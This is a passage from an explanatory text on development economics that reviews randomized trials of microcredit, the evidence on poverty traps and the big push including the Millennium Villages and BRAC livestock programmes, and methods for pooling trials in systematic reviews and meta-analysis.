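Spandana had expected 80 percent of eligible households to become clients quickly, but only 18 percent did. Other lenders also moved into both the treated and comparison neighbourhoods, so at the first survey 26.7 percent of households in the treated areas had a microloan, compared with 18.3 percent in the comparison areas.

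Most households in the treated areas had not borrowed. The researchers still compared everyone surveyed in treated areas with everyone surveyed in the others, because comparing borrowers with non-borrowers would have reintroduced selection bias. The result is an intention-to-treat effect, the effect of being offered a programme whether or not people take it up. For total household spending, it was 10 rupees per person per month, with a standard error of 37, compared with an average of 1,419.

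A simple division turns it into an effect on those who borrowed because of the new branch:

effect on borrowers = intention-to-treat effect ÷ difference in take-up

= 10.24 ÷ (0.267 − 0.183) = 122 rupees, or about 9 percent.

The step assumes that a branch affects households only through the loans they take. It fails if neighbours benefit too, or if people save less because they know they could borrow. Banerjee and colleagues thought such effects quite possible and used only the intention-to-treat figures. The 122 rupees would also describe only people who borrowed because a branch was nearby, which leaves out the keenest borrowers, who could find a loan anyway.

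Division by a small number also magnifies the uncertainty. The 90 percent confidence interval for borrowers runs from a fall of 43 percent in spending to a rise of 60 percent. Using the formula for the smallest detectable effect, the trial could reliably have found an effect on borrowers' spending only if it was at least

2.8 × 37.22 ÷ 0.084 = 1,240 rupees,

which is nearly as much as people spent in total. Had the difference in take-up been 80 points, the same sample could have detected about 130 rupees. So the trial was good at scoring what a branch does for a neighbourhood's likely borrowers, and poor at scoring what a loan does for a borrower.

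### The Hyderabad results

At the first survey, households in treated areas were no more likely to own a business than households elsewhere. Their total spending was about the same, but they spent 20 rupees more per month on durable goods such as refrigerators and motorcycles, a rise of about 17 percent. They spent 23 rupees less on festivals and "temptation goods", which included alcohol, tobacco, gambling and other things people had said they would like to spend less on.

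Businesses that existed before Spandana arrived earned on average 2,105 rupees a month more than those in comparison areas, about double the profit. But almost all of the gain went to the top 5 percent of businesses. The median new business earned 1,250 rupees less in treated areas than in comparison areas, and fewer new businesses had any employees. Presumably easier credit led people with weaker prospects to start businesses.

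To avoid testing too many outcomes, Banerjee and colleagues combined each family of outcomes into one index and tightened the significance test to account for the number of indices. The index of business outcomes for all households rose by 0.036 standard deviations, which was significant before this correction but not after it. An index of 16 social outcomes, including women's say in household decisions and children's schooling, did not change, and the data ruled out a gain above 0.05 standard deviations.

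### Five more trials

The same journal issue included trials from five other countries, and all six teams reported a common set of outcomes, so none could report only the favorable ones.

- In rural Morocco, Bruno Crépon and colleagues found about 10 percentage points more borrowing in villages that a lender had entered. Likely borrowers invested more in their own farms and businesses and made more profit. They also earned less from casual labour, so neither income nor consumption rose overall.
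- In Mexico, Manuela Angelucci, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman followed the expansion of Compartamos, a lender that charged about 110 percent a year. Borrowing from it rose by 10 points. Across 37 outcomes, including business activity, income and spending, they found no transformative effect, though some of their estimates were imprecise.
- In rural Ethiopia, borrowing rose much more, by 36 percent on Banerjee and colleagues' figure. Alessandro Tarozzi, Jaikishan Desai and Kristin Johnson could detect no effect on most outcomes, which included income from crops, livestock and small businesses.
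- In rural Mongolia, Orazio Attanasio and colleagues worked with women who had already shown interest in a loan. Where lenders offered group loans, more women ran businesses and households consumed more food, but income did not change. Individual loans had no significant effect on poverty.
- In Bosnia, Britta Augsburg and colleagues randomized loans among applicants whom a lender would narrowly have turned down. Those offered a loan were more often self-employed and did less wage work, with some sign of higher profits. Their consumption and savings fell, and teenagers aged 16 to 19 worked more in the family business.

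The main weakness of the Hyderabad trial was low take-up. The trials in Ethiopia, Mongolia and Bosnia led a much larger share of the people they studied to borrow, and still found no large gains in household income. Low take-up therefore cannot be the whole reason the Hyderabad trial found so little.

Critics such as Bédécarrats, Guérin and Roubaud (2020) remain unpersuaded. In a chapter on the six trials in *Randomized Control Trials in the Field of Development*, which they edited, they examine whether each result holds for the people studied, how well it transfers elsewhere, and the ethics. Banerjee and colleagues concede several such points about their own trial: take-up was low, Hyderabad was booming, and Spandana lent for profit and had kept the largest slums out of the study because it was eager to start lending there. They are reassured by similar findings in other countries, but those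 findings are less reassuring if the trials share a weakness, as trials that depend on a lender's cooperation may well do.

The sharpest dispute is about Morocco. The three editors and Solène Morvant-Roux re-analysed the Moroccan data and reported coding and sampling errors. They also found that the results depended on which extreme values the original team had dropped, and that the two groups already differed before the lending began. Crépon and his co-authors replied that their main conclusions held after the errors were corrected. If the critics are right, the reported rise in investment and profit is unreliable. That rise was one of the better results for microcredit in the whole set, so their objection weakens the trial without supporting the doctrine.

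### Microcredit claims after the trials

Lenders' claim that there was a huge unmet need for credit failed most clearly. In Hyderabad, only a third of likely borrowers had a microloan even after three years. The claim that access to loans lifts the average poor household out of poverty also failed, both in the individual trials and when their data were later pooled. The trials did not show the promised broad change in women's lives either, although those results varied between countries.

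The trials supported a more modest claim, that loans help some people buy something large and help some existing businesses grow. They gave little support to the opposite claim, that microcredit typically ruins people, which was common after reports of suicides among indebted borrowers in Andhra Pradesh, the state around Hyderabad. In Hyderabad, households in treated areas were six percentage points less likely to report ever having been late on a payment. But an average over thousands of households could easily miss a few that were ruined.

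Later work has been more favorable to the loans. In late 2010 the state government effectively shut microlending down, and a third survey in Hyderabad followed about two years later. *Can Microfinance Unlock a Poverty Trap for Some Entrepreneurs?* (Banerjee, Duflo, Kinnan and Emily Breza, 2019) found that households that had run a business before Spandana arrived now had 35 percent more business assets than similar households in comparison areas, and twice the revenue. Other households gained almost nothing. The earlier surveys had already pointed to households with existing businesses, so the result is only partly a fresh test. Still, it suggests that an average near zero can hide large, lasting gains for a minority.

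Breza and Kinnan (2021) used the shutdown as evidence. Credit fell sharply in districts elsewhere in India whose lenders had lost money in Andhra Pradesh, and wages and consumption fell too. Comparing neighbourhoods within one city would miss most of an effect like this, because their residents look for work in the same labour market.

### Phased roll-out and the ethics of withholding

A lender can choose to stay out of 52 neighbourhoods, but the early experimenters found that governments are reluctant to leave people out. Governments can seldom reach everybody at once, though, so they can phase in a programme. In a phased roll-out, people are chosen at random to go first, and those still waiting are the comparison group.

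Mexico ran a randomized trial of Progresa, its programme of conditional payments to poor families. Of the 506 villages in the evaluation, 320 started in 1998 and 186 waited until around the end of 1999. T. Paul Schultz (2004) compared the two groups and found that the programme raised the share of children who went on to secondary school after finishing primary by about 11 percentage points, from 58 percent. Few trials have tested a national programme while the government was running it.

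Once the waiting villages join, researchers can compare only families who got the money early with families who got it late. The Hyderabad trial had the same problem, because Spandana was free to enter the comparison areas from 2008. By the second survey about a third of households in both groups had microloans, and the groups differed mostly in how long they had been borrowing. Families who expect to get a programme soon may also change their behaviour while they wait. Random assignment can also leave the groups unbalanced. Jere Behrman and Petra Todd checked Progresa's villages and found that their averages matched, but that individual households differed somewhat more often than they should have under random assignment.

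Phased roll-out softens the oldest objection to trials, that researchers withhold help from people who need it. Ravallion describes the worry as twofold, since a lottery leaves out some people who need help and serves others who don't. Defenders usually reply, correctly, that if money or staff are short then somebody has to wait, and a lottery is a fair way to choose. But a lottery also gives up the option of starting with the poorest villages. How much is lost depends on whether officials know who would benefit most and would act on it. Researchers can reduce the loss by drawing lots only among places that are about equally poor.

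Doctors have a stricter rule, called equipoise, that they should randomize patients only when experts are unsure which treatment is better. The collection by Bédécarrats and colleagues includes a chapter by Michel Abramowicz, a cardiologist, and Ariane Szafarz on whether economists should care about equipoise. Progresa fits the rule awkwardly, because nobody seriously doubted that poor families would be better off with more money. The uncertainty was whether the conditions and the cash would change schooling and health by enough to justify the cost, which matters far more to a treasury than to families waiting for the program.

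Microcredit came much closer to equipoise because loans can hurt as well as help, so the ethical concern is for the treated households. The Indian institute that organized the Hyderabad experiment had no ethics review board at the time, but MIT and Northwestern University approved the data analysis and the continuing data collection. Spandana, the lender, needed no review board's permission to open branches. Without the trial, it would probably have lent to many of the same women, and nobody would have measured the effects.

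## The big push, from national plan to household trial

Unlike microcredit, the big push began as a plan for a whole region. Over the decades, its supporters narrowed it to countries, then to clusters of villages, and finally to single households. The evidence improved at each step, but the claim also changed.

### Why no factory pays alone

In 1989 Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny turned Rosenstein-Rodan's argument about the shoe factory into equations. The invented numbers below follow a simplified version of one of their models.

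Imagine a country with no foreign trade, where 1,000 workers make ten goods by hand. Each worker makes one unit a day and earns 1. Everyone splits their spending equally among the ten goods, so people buy 100 units of each. An investor is considering a factory for one of them. It would need 20 workers just to keep running, and every further worker would make two units. It would have to pay 1.5 to draw people into factory work, and it could not charge more than 1 per unit, because customers would go back to handmade goods. So

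profit = units sold − 1.5 × (20 + units sold ÷ 2)

If the factory opens alone, nearly all of its customers still earn 1. Its own workers have a little more to spend, so it sells about 103 units. It needs 71.6 workers to make them, and their wages total 107.4, so it loses about 4.

If all ten factories open together, each employs 100 workers, 80 of whom make 160 units. Wages and profits across the country add up to 1,600, exactly enough to buy everything the factories make. Each factory sells 160 units, pays 150 in wages and earns a profit of 10.

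Income is 60 percent higher with the factories, yet no investor would open the first one, because everyone would gain if they invested together but anyone who invested alone would lose. This coordination failure is an example of a poverty trap, in which poverty itself keeps a country or person poor, although they would stay richer if they had started richer.

The trap in this example is easy to remove. If factories have to pay only 1.4, a factory earns about 3 even if no others are built. A factory that can sell abroad at the same price doesn't need richer neighbours either, since it can make its 160 units and export what they don't buy. In *Poverty Traps* (2026), a review of the field, Bandiera, Burgess and colleagues also consider this kind of trap less likely in small economies that are open to trade. Whether the doctrine applies therefore depends on wages, costs and markets, which differ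 between countries and have to be measured.

### Stagnation and takeoffs

Supporters of the doctrine also promised that an initial push of aid and investment would make a country "take off" into steady growth. The economist Walt Rostow popularized the term in 1960. *Reliving the '50s* (Easterly 2005) tested the doctrine with data on 137 countries.

He first asked whether incomes in the poorest countries had stagnated. The figures are average yearly growth in income per head, and the poorest fifth are the countries that were poorest when each period began.

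| Period | Poorest fifth, % | All others, % |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–2001 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 1950–1975 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 1975–2001 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 1985–2001 | 0.2 | 1.3 |

Over the half century, the poorest countries more than doubled their incomes, growing at almost the same rate as the rest. Only the period after 1985 looks like a trap, and 11 of the 28 countries that were poorest in 1985 had fallen into the bottom fifth since 1950. Easterly also found that corrupt and undemocratic governments explained the slow growth after 1985 better than initial poverty did, although that result comes from a growth regression and deserves the usual caution.

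*Do Poverty Traps Exist?* (Kraay and McKenzie, 2014) reports a similar result for 110 countries between 1960 and 2010. The poorest fifth grew by 2.2 percent a year, slightly more than the average of 1.9. A few countries did stagnate. Income per head rose only from $347 to $396 in Burundi and fell from $2,491 to $2,289 in Nicaragua. But Nicaragua was seven times as rich as Burundi at the start, so if both were too poor to save, the income a country needs before it can save would have to be much higher in Nicaragua.

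Takeoffs proved rare as well. Easterly counted a country as taking off if its growth went from roughly zero to more than 1.5 percent a year and stayed there. Among today's rich countries only Japan qualified, and among 44 developing countries only Hong Kong, India, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan's neighbor Thailand did. Loosening the threshold for initial growth and tightening the one for later growth produced a different list of six countries. A statistical test for breaks in each country's growth identified only one takeoff in 139 countries, in Costa Rica in 1945. Under either of the first two rules, eight Asian takeoffs began between about 1950 and 1975. Only those in Indonesia, South Korea and Taiwan came with more aid, relative to income, than the median developing country received.

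These rules are probably too strict. The first excludes China because its income was shrinking slightly before 1950, and Easterly wanted to leave out countries that were merely recovering. But his main finding, that few countries went from stagnation to lasting growth with large amounts of aid, does not depend on China.

A more serious limit of the stagnation test, which Easterly acknowledges, is that it can detect only a trap that stops growth altogether. A coordination failure need not stop growth. Suppose that better tools double what every worker in the invented country makes, by hand or in a factory, and that wages double too. Income doubles, but a lone factory still loses money. An economy can therefore grow for decades and remain far below the income it could reach if its investors acted together.

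Economists look for that kind of trap by fitting models like Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny's to real data and calculating whether a second, richer outcome was possible. Kraay and McKenzie describe two such attempts, with different results. Bryan Graham and Jonathan Temple studied 127 countries and put about a quarter of them, mostly poor ones, in the worse of two possible outcomes. Moving to the better one would have doubled or tripled their incomes, but closed only a small part of the gap between poor and rich countries. Elizabeth Caucutt and Krishna Kumar found that small changes in their model's assumptions tended to eliminate the trap. Where it survived, a one-time subsidy of about 5 percent of income was enough to end it. Many poor countries have received far more aid than that, so either the model is wrong or the aid was spent on the wrong things.

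The older idea that poor countries are trapped because they cannot save did worse. It holds only if saving stays flat while a country is very poor and then rises steeply at some higher income. Aart Kraay and Claudio Raddatz found that saving rises with income, but that it rises most steeply at incomes low enough for countries to reach without a push.

### Pushes within countries

Some governments have carried out a big push in only one region or group of industries, so researchers can compare the places or industries that got the push with those that didn't. Bandiera and colleagues review several studies that do this.

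From 1933 the United States built dams, roads and other infrastructure in the Tennessee Valley. Patrick Kline and Enrico Moretti found that manufacturing there kept growing after the programme ended, as it should after a successful push. They also estimated that losses elsewhere in the country fully offset the gains from firms clustering together, though the infrastructure itself raised national output. Italy subsidized its south from 1950 to 1992. Twenty years after the subsidies ended, employment in manufacturing and services was still 28 percent higher in the places that had received the money, but the programme had drawn workers and capital from other regions, which halved the direct gains.

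South Korea is a better case for the doctrine. Between 1973 and 1979 its government gave heavy industry cheap credit, tax breaks and trade protection. Nathan Lane found that output and exports in the favoured industries stayed higher after the support ended, and that firms that bought from them gained too, with little sign of harm to other industries. In India, Tishara Garg studied more than 4,000 industrial zones and tried to separate the effect of roads and cheap land from the effect of each firm expecting, because of the zone, that others would come. She attributed about a third of the growth in jobs to that expectation.

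Garg's result is the closest anyone has come to observing Rosenstein-Rodan's mechanism. It relies on a model to estimate outcomes that never happened, so it is much less secure than a trial result. None of these governments chose its regions or industries by lottery.

### The Millennium Villages

The big push had been out of favour among aid agencies for decades when it returned in 2005. That January, a UN commission told governments that poor countries were in a poverty trap and needed a big push of basic investments. Easterly counted 449 recommended interventions in its report. British prime minister Tony Blair called for "a big, big push forward" in Africa. Jeffrey Sachs, the Columbia University economist who led the commission, compared a poor country to a road with impassable stretches. Repairing them might double the road's usable length but would far more than double its value. He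 thought aid could end by 2025 if it was large enough.

Sachs had already begun to demonstrate the idea in 2004 in Sauri, a group of villages in western Kenya. The Millennium Villages Project later spread to 14 clusters of villages across Africa. Each received a package that included fertilizer, mosquito nets, schools, clinics, roads, water pipes and small loans. The package cost about $150 per villager per year for five years, roughly as much as the villagers earned. The project said that people in the poorest parts of rural Africa could lift themselves out of extreme poverty in that time.

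Governments and aid agencies had tried similar packages before, mostly with poor results. In 1979 Kenya began a five-year programme of fertilizer, credit, roads and livestock for 40,000 households, partly in the same region as Sauri. Five years after it ended, the World Bank concluded that the programme had made no lasting difference to farmers. In the late 1990s, a project in southwest China gave 1,800 villages a similar mix. Incomes rose faster there than in comparison villages while the project was funded, but five years later the comparison villages had gained just as much. A good evaluation of the Millennium Villages would therefore have needed both a comparison group and a long follow-up.

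Its first evaluation had neither. In 2010 the project reported on five sites after three years, by comparing each with its own past. According to Clemens and Demombynes (2010), in *When Does Rigorous Impact Evaluation Make a Difference?*, the design had several weaknesses that no later analysis could repair:

- Staff chose the sites by judgement, so the villages may have been unusually promising.
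- They chose the comparison villages by judgement too, and collected no data there before the project began.
- The number of sites was small, and the planned follow-up was short.

Michael Clemens and Gabriel Demombynes could still do better than a simple before-and-after comparison. National household surveys showed how life had changed in the countryside around the sites in Kenya, Ghana and Nigeria. They subtracted that change from the change in the project villages, a method called difference-in-differences:

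effect = (after − before, in the project villages) − (after − before, in the surrounding area)

The project had listed a fourfold rise in mobile phone ownership among its biggest impacts in Sauri, but phones had spread about as fast in the rest of the region. After correction for regional trends, the estimated effects in Kenya and Ghana were often about half as large as the simple before-and-after changes, and a few disappeared or turned negative. The correction mattered less in Nigeria, where it substantially reduced four of the nine estimates, compared with eight of nine in Ghana and six of seven in Kenya.

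Clemens and Demombynes did not claim to have found the true effects. Difference-in-differences assumes that the villages would otherwise have followed the same trend as their surroundings, and its result depends on how one measures the trend. Maize yields rose from 1.9 to 5.0 tonnes per hectare in Sauri, and from about 0.6 to 1.25 tonnes in the surrounding lowlands over a similar period. Sauri gained far more in tonnes but only slightly more in proportion, since yields grew 2.6-fold there and 2.2-fold around it.

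The project's staff replied that the comparison was misleading because the surrounding areas were also receiving nets, fertilizer and other help. But the project villages would have received much of the same help without Sachs, so the counterfactual should include it.

The dispute peaked in 2012, when the project's researchers reported in *The Lancet* that child deaths were falling three times as fast in the villages as in the rural areas of the same countries. *The New Transparency in Development Economics* (Clemens and Demombynes, 2013) recounts that both rates were wrong, and that child mortality had fallen more slowly at the project's sites than nationally. One mistake was to compare the villages with national data from before the recent improvement. The critics pointed out the errors on a blog within two days, the project acknowledged them, and the journal printed a retraction. Sachs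 conceded that the villages should be compared with national trends over the same years.

In the project's final evaluation, published in 2018, Shira Mitchell, Sachs and colleagues matched villages at ten sites with similar villages nearby and surveyed both in 2015. The project villages did significantly better on 30 of 40 outcomes, with the largest gains in farming and health, but they met only about a third of the project's targets. Households owned more assets, but the evaluation found no significant effect on poverty measured by consumption. The evaluators chose the comparison villages long after the project began and had no earlier surveys of them, so they could not check whether the two groups had started out equal.

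A site in northern Ghana came closer to a fair test. The British aid department, which paid for it, required an independent evaluation, partly because of the public argument about earlier evaluations. Researchers surveyed the project villages and comparison villages before the work began in 2012 and followed them until it ended. *Aiming high and falling low*, published by Edoardo Masset and colleagues in 2020, reported improvements on a minority of the development goals and no detectable fall in poverty. The budget was $27.1 million for about 6,000 households, or roughly $4,500 each.

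### A cow instead of a plan

BRAC, a large Bangladeshi development organization, tried a smaller push. It gave very poor women a productive asset, usually livestock, along with training and regular visits for about two years. Most of these women worked as casual farm labourers or maids. Better-off women in the same villages raised livestock, which brought a higher and steadier income, but few labourers could afford a cow.

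The programme was small enough to randomize. In 2015 Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo, Dean Karlan and colleagues published trials of versions of it in Ethiopia, Ghana, Honduras, India, Pakistan and Peru, with about 10,500 households in all. The package also included food or cash to live on at first, coaching, and encouragement to save. It lasted two years, and the researchers surveyed people when it ended and again a year later. At the first survey, the pooled results showed gains on all ten groups of outcomes, which included consumption, assets, income and mental health. Eight of the ten were still significant a year later. The estimated benefits exceeded the costs in five countries, by a wide margin in India. They did not in Honduras, largely because many of the chickens given to households died of disease.

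The gains were small in absolute terms. Kraay and McKenzie reviewed early results from Bangladesh and from West Bengal, the site of the Indian trial, and put the gains at six or seven US cents a day. They described the programmes as moving people from extremely poor to just poor, and wanted to know what happened later. In West Bengal, Banerjee, Duflo and Garima Sharma followed households for ten years and found that the gains grew for seven years and then held steady. In another Indian programme, in Andhra Pradesh, Jonathan Morduch and colleagues found no effect on income, apparently because wage jobs had opened up and the comparison group did just as well without livestock.

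The trials are better evidence for a package than the Millennium Villages were. In Ghana, researchers also gave some households only the animals and others only a savings account, and neither produced the lasting gains of the full programme. But the six-country trial could not show whether households had been in a poverty trap, because training might raise a family's earnings permanently even if no threshold had held it back.

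### The $504 threshold

The theory of a poverty trap predicts something more specific than a lasting average gain. If two families have equal abilities, but one receives slightly more than it needs to escape and the other slightly less, the gap in their wealth should grow.

Clare Balboni and co-authors tested this in 2022 with BRAC's programme in Bangladesh. BRAC had randomized the timing of the programme across more than 1,300 villages, so 6,732 very poor women became eligible either in 2007 or after 2011. The researchers surveyed the women every two or three years until 2018 and estimated how a household's assets in 2011 depended on its assets in 2007, including the livestock it had just received.

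They found a threshold at 9,309 taka, or $504 adjusted for local prices. Households that started above it could expect to own more four years later, while those below it could expect to own less. The women had all received similar animals, so small differences in what they already owned, and in the local value of the animals, determined whether they started above or below the threshold. By 2018 the gap had widened, and households that had started above the threshold owned more, consumed more, were more likely to have land and had moved into better work. In villages still waiting for the programme, households with a little more than their neighbours tended to slip back to the same low level.

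The programme was assigned to villages at random, but whether a woman started just above $504 was not random. Women with slightly more savings or a few more tools may also have been more capable, and their advantage could have grown for that reason. In the control villages, the slightly richer women did not pull ahead, which is evidence against this explanation but does not rule it out, since ability might matter only once a woman has a cow to manage.

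In 2026, Dean Karlan and colleagues raised another difficulty with the same data. The price of a cow varied between villages, and the signs of a trap varied with it. Bandiera and colleagues reply that a trap would produce this pattern, because the same animal is worth more where cows are expensive, so the transfer carries nearly everyone over a fixed threshold and leaves too few below to reveal it. The same pattern would also appear if high-price villages had no threshold, and Bandiera and colleagues accept that current data cannot distinguish the two explanations. Three of the four wrote the Bangladesh study with Balboni and the fourth helped to run the original trial, so they are also defending their own work.

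Other evidence suggests that such thresholds exist in some places but not in many others. Cattle herders in southern Ethiopia seem to need about 15 to 20 animals before they can move with the seasons to better pasture, and families with fewer tend to stay poor. But most poor people have more than one way to earn a living. Among 2,200 small urban businesses in Sri Lanka, a tenth had started with $100 or less, and start-up costs rose from there without any obvious gap. Kraay and McKenzie argue that people who can start small and reinvest should be able to work their way out of poverty gradually. In India, a study of 7,500 rural households over 30 years found no poverty trap, though it did find that upper-caste families settled at about three times the wealth of families from disadvantaged castes.

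Edward Jee's 2025 analysis of 27 trials of cash and asset transfers is the widest attempt so far to measure how common traps are. It covers nearly 75,000 households in 17 countries. He found signs of a threshold in about half of the trials and estimated that 59 percent of households were below one, but only 25 percent were trapped. The others below a threshold would either save enough to cross it or stay poor even if they crossed. These shares depend on his model of how people save and could be quite different under another model.

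### The nation, the village and the household

The national doctrine is wrong about stagnation and aid. Poor countries mostly grew, and few of the sudden accelerations in growth followed large amounts of aid. The coordination failure it assumes is still plausible, and evidence from South Korea and India offers some support for it at the scale of an industry or district. Bandiera and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the idea, conclude that a simultaneous national push "might not be necessary". I would add that no one has shown that such a push has ever worked through the mechanism Rosenstein-Rodan described.

 

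The village version of the big push has the clearest score. Its supporters set the goal of ending extreme poverty in five years, and neither final evaluation found that consumption poverty fell. Health and farming in the villages improved, but a funder would want to know what else the money could have bought. Clemens and Demombynes point out that a mosquito net costs about $10 per household to make and deliver, while the project cost thousands. If nets produced much of the fall in child deaths, spending the same budget on nets alone might have saved many more children.

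The household version passed the test that the other two failed, since a single, temporary push raised incomes for years in several countries. It is unsettled whether the push works by freeing people from a trap, but for an agency deciding whether to fund it, the answer mainly affects how much to give and to whom. The household results do not vindicate the national doctrine, because a woman with a cow does not need others to invest at the same time. Maitreesh Ghatak and Andrew Newman also argued in 2025 that an economy can be trapped when none of its households are, and vice versa.

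## Combining trials and carrying results to other places

The six-country livestock trials could yield one average because their teams planned the surveys together. Most trials of a policy come from separate teams that picked different places, measured different things and published years apart. To score a general claim with them, someone has to find the trials, decide which to trust and combine them. Then someone has to judge what the combined result means for a place where nobody has run a trial.

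### Systematic reviews

A systematic review is a search for and appraisal of all studies on a question by rules fixed in advance. The reviewers publish those rules in a protocol before they start, for much the same reason that researchers write an analysis plan for a trial. The work has five steps:

1. **Question.** The reviewers name the programme, the people, the comparison and the outcomes. "Does microcredit work?" might become "Does access to small loans raise household business profit, compared with no new access?"
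2. **Search.** They look through databases, working papers, trial registries and the references of studies they already have, so that famous trials do not crowd out obscure ones.
3. **Inclusion.** They apply the entry rules, usually with two people screening each study separately. The economist Rachael Meager, for *Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit Expansions* (2019), accepted a study only if it expanded access to microcredit, assigned that access at random and appeared before February 2015. Seven studies qualified.
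4. **Appraisal.** They judge how likely each study is to be biased, by checking how the researchers drew lots, how many people dropped out and whether the reported outcomes were the planned ones.
5. **Pooling.** They convert the results to a common unit and combine them statistically, which is called meta-analysis.

The choice of which studies to include can change the combined result. Meager found that microcredit probably raises profit a little, while an earlier analysis by the economist Eva Vivalt, which also included studies without random assignment, found a small fall in profit.

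Cochrane, founded in Britain in 1993, reviews health care and publishes the handbook that many other reviewers follow. The Campbell Collaboration, named after the psychologist who wrote "Reforms as experiments", has applied similar rules to education, crime, social welfare and development since 2000. 3ie funds reviews and draws evidence gap maps, which are grids of programmes against outcomes that show where studies exist. It also keeps a database of evaluations in developing countries. Ravallion reports that by 2015 the database held 4,501 published evaluations, all but 163 from 2000 or later. About 60 percent of those from 2000 or later used random assignment.

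Reviewers who skip the fifth step tend to count how many studies found a significant effect. This is a poor method because several weak results in the same direction can add up to a strong one. Four of the seven trials Meager pooled found fairly large but insignificant gains in profit. Abhijit Banerjee, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman, who introduced the journal issue containing six of the trials, guessed by eye that pooling would reveal a significant gain, but Meager's analysis did not find one.

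### The average effect and the next place

The simplest meta-analysis assumes that a programme has the same true effect everywhere and that studies differ only by chance. The livestock researchers made this assumption when they put households from all six countries into one regression. A random-effects model lets the truth differ between places as well:

true effect in place k = μ + u

estimate from place k = true effect in place k + e

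Here μ is the average effect across places, and u is how far the true effect in place k differs from that average. The typical size of u is τ, the standard deviation of the true effects. The study's chance error is e, and its typical size is the study's standard error.

Suppose that nine trials of an invented programme estimate its effect on school enrolment, in percentage points, as −3, 1, 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 9 and 13. Each has a standard error of 3. The average is 5 and the variance of the nine estimates is 25. Chance error accounts for 3² = 9 of that variance, which leaves

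τ² = 25 − 9 = 16, so τ = 4.

The standard error of the average is √(25/9), or 1.67. The 95 percent range for the average effect is therefore

5 ± 1.96 × 1.67, or about 1.7 to 8.3.

The programme clearly works on average. But a minister in a tenth country wants to know the effect there, which could be well above or below the average:

5 ± 1.96 × √(16 + 1.67²), or about −3.5 to 13.5.

The programme would have roughly a one in eight chance of lowering enrolment in her country. With only nine trials, τ is uncertain, so the range should be even wider. If the reviewers had assumed the same effect everywhere, they would have told her to expect an effect between 3 and 7.

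The model also revises each trial's result, a method statisticians call partial pooling. Chance accounts for 36 percent (9/25) of the variance, so each estimate moves 36 percent of the way towards the average. The 13 becomes 10.1 and the −3 becomes −0.1, so the programme probably did nothing in the one country where it seemed to do harm.

### Missing and outdated studies

All of this assumes that the reviewers have found every trial. Publication bias arises when studies with striking results are more likely to be published. In the invented example, an estimate is significant only if it is above 1.96 × 3, or 5.9. If journals publish only significant estimates, the reviewers will find 7, 9, 9 and 13, which average 9.5, nearly double the true figure. These four estimates also differ by less than chance would normally produce, so the reviewers would estimate τ as zero and tell the minister that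 the programme works equally well everywhere.

Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos obtained the results of 126 trials, published or not, by two US "nudge units", government teams that test small changes such as reworded letters. Collins, in *Generalisability*, a teaching text on trial design, quotes their comparison with similar trials in academic journals. The nudges in the journal trials raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points on average, while those in the nudge units' trials raised it by 1.4. DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70 percent of the gap to selective publication, which small samples made worse.

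Trial registries help reviewers find studies that began but never reported results. Statisticians can also estimate how much less often insignificant results are published and give more weight to the few that are, but this correction depends on a model of how journals choose what to publish.

Reviews also go out of date. Meager's search closed in February 2015, and her article appeared in January 2019. In a living systematic review, the team repeats the search every few months and revises the result when new evidence could change it. Cochrane began piloting these around 2017, and several groups kept running reviews of treatments during the Covid-19 pandemic. In 2024 the Wellcome Trust and Britain's public research funder pledged tens of millions of pounds for faster reviews, partly to build AI tools that search and screen studies. Each new analysis is another opportunity for a chance result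 to look significant, so a living review needs a stricter significance threshold or a method that does not depend on one.

### Seven microcredit trials, pooled

Meager applied a Bayesian random-effects model to household data from the six trials published together in 2015 and an earlier one in the Philippines. The model starts from a loose prior guess, which treats absurdly large effects as unlikely, and updates it with the data. The figures are in dollars of local purchasing power per household every two weeks, with 95 percent ranges.

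| Outcome | Assuming one effect everywhere | Allowing effects to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Business profit | 7.3 (−1.8 to 16.3) | 6.8 (−3.0 to 24.5) |
| Business revenue | 22.5 (4.6 to 40.4) | 14.5 (−1.4 to 43.5) |
| Consumption | 4.6 (−1.1 to 10.4) | 3.4 (−6.3 to 13.2) |
| Temptation goods | −0.6 (−1.1 to −0.2) | −0.8 (−3.3 to 1.3) |

The effects on revenue and temptation goods would count as significant under the first method but not under the second. Households in the comparison groups made about $95 of profit every two weeks, so a gain of $7 is too small to transform anyone's life. Meager put the chance that the average effect on profit is negative at about 15 percent. In the next comparable place, there is a 25 percent chance of a negative effect, a 50 percent chance of a gain between $0 and $11, and a 25 percent chance of a larger gain.

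She concluded that about 60 percent of the variation between the trials was chance error, and that results in one place are therefore a reasonable guide to results in another. That figure is an average of three measures of pooling, which give about 42, 57 and 80 percent when each is averaged over the six outcomes. The lowest comes from the conventional measure, the one used to calculate the 36 percent in the invented example. So whether most of the variation is chance error depends on the measure, although all three imply that effects differ less between trials than the raw results suggest.

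In the pooled data, the two trials with take-up above 80 percent did not have reliably larger effects, which is another reason to doubt that low take-up explains why the effects were small. Meager also checked whether households that already had a business gained most in the other trials that recorded prior ownership, as they had in Hyderabad. Households without a business gained almost exactly nothing in profit in every country. Those with one gained more on average, but their gain was negligible in some countries and looked negative in others. Households with an existing business made up 27 percent of households in her earlier working paper, *Understanding the Impact of Microcredit Expansions* (2015).

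An average can also be a bad summary when a few businesses earn far more than the rest. Meager (2022), in *Aggregating distributional treatment effects*, therefore compared the whole range of profits in treated and comparison areas. She found a precisely estimated zero effect from the 5th to the 75th percentile. Near the top, the estimated effect was large but very uncertain.

Critics of the original trials think pooling them was bound to fail. Developing Economics' *Misunderstanding the average impact of microcredit* (2019) argues that an analysis built on flawed trials inherits their flaws. That is correct for any flaw the trials share, because a random-effects model separates chance error from real differences between trials but would not remove a bias common to all seven. The critics also call randomized trials a fundamentally flawed way to assess impact, which would rule out the pooled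 result whatever it had been.

### Vivalt's study of twenty programmes

Microcredit is only one programme, and its trials are unusually comparable. To learn how well results carry over in general, Vivalt used data on 20 types of development programme, from bed nets and school meals to rural electrification. The data came from AidGrade, a non-profit she founded in 2012 that collects evaluations of such programmes. According to Collins's summary of the published article, she had 15,024 estimates from 635 papers. Predicting the direction of an effect from a similar study elsewhere is right 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. A simple prediction of the effect's size is typically wrong by about 249 percent.

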